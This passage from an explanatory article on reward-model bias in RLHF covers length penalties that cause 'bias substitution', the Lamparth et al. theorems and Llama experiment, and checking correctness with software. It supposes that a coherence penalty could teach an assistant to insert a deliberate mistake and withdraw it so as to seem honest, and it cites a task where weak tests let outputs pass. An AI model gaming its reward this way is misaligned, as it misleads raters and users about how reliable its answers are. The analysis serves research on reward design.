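where β sets the strength of that penalty. Take β = 0.2 and a model that starts by writing the three dialogues 50%, 49% and 1% of the time. After training on the corrected reward, it writes B 94% of the time. If it starts at 40%, 30% and 30%, it writes B only 27% of the time and the confident, disjointed dialogue 73% of the time. The reward model and its test results are the same in both cases.

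Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this for single answers. They classify corrections by whether true quality improves and whether another misleading cue shifts. A correction succeeds if quality rises and no other cue shifts. It can also raise quality while shifting another cue, as in the second case above. If another cue shifts and quality does not rise, they call the result bias substitution. If quality falls with no such shift, the developer has overcorrected.

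Their first theorem is that no measurement on a fixed test set can always tell these four outcomes apart, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. They prove this by constructing four starting models that have identical test results but reach four different outcomes after training. Their second theorem is that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by training with and without the correction, then comparing the true quality of what the two models write and how much they use every other misleading cue. In practice, a developer can only measure the cues on a list, and training may make the model rely on one that is missing.

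#### A penalty on length

To show substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty settings, including no penalty. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

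Without the penalty, RLHF left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes. But the experiment does not show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact or mention an alternative. Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor the model's tendency to give way to users changed, so the side effects were specific and a developer could easily have missed them.

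Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. On one benchmark, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced models preferred shorter answers after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had preferred longer ones before it. On GSM8K, using one corrected model to choose between solutions lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

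A survey of 30 published works on correcting reward bias found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. Some of the corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the works showed that true quality improved after training or selection, but they did not measure whether other misleading cues had shifted.

#### What a penalty on coherence might do

Nobody has run the same experiment with coherence, so these effects are inferred. Penalizing coherence could give confident wording or technical detail more influence on ratings, because both can impress a rater even when the turns aren't linked. It could also teach an assistant to make a small mistake on purpose and then withdraw it. The dialogue would look honest and contain a contradiction, but its main claims would be no better checked than before.

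A penalty would also lower the score of the dialogue that was right from the start more than it would lower B's. In Lamparth and colleagues' terms, this would be overcorrection if quality fell and no other misleading cue became stronger.

A developer who wanted to give coherence less weight could test the change with at least two different starting models. After a short round of training, the developer would measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, plus technical detail and coherence for dialogues. The change would have worked if more answers were correct and the correct dialogues were still easy to follow.

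### Taking the reward from outside the dialogue

For some questions, developers can use software instead of raters to check correctness, so the coherence of the dialogue cannot influence the result. The software can run a program against tests, compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or check every step of a formal proof.

The check has to be thorough. Two easy tests were not enough in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Even when software checks a proof, someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the user asked.

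Software can check only part of a typical conversation this way. In the disease example, it can calculate 9% from the prevalence and the test's two error rates. It cannot easily determine whether a prevalence of 1% applies to this user, who may have symptoms or a family history. It also can't determine whether the user should arrange leave from work, or how to explain the result to someone who is frightened. A check on the final figure alone would give full marks to a rambling dialogue that happened to end with 9%, so the reward should still include some credit for coherence.

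Even partial coverage could change what a reward model learns. With the weights used earlier, raters chose A over B in 65% of comparisons. If software or an expert settled a share q of these comparisons and always chose B, A would win overall in

(1 − q) × 65%

of them, which is less than half once q exceeds about 23%. A reward model that could tell the two kinds of dialogue apart would then score B higher.

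Checking only some comparisons for correctness assumes that they resemble the unchecked ones. If all the checks are in mathematics and programming, a reward model can learn to reward correctness in those subjects and coherence in all others. To avoid this, a developer would have to select dialogues for checking at random from every subject, including medicine and law, where an expert may need an hour to settle one comparison.
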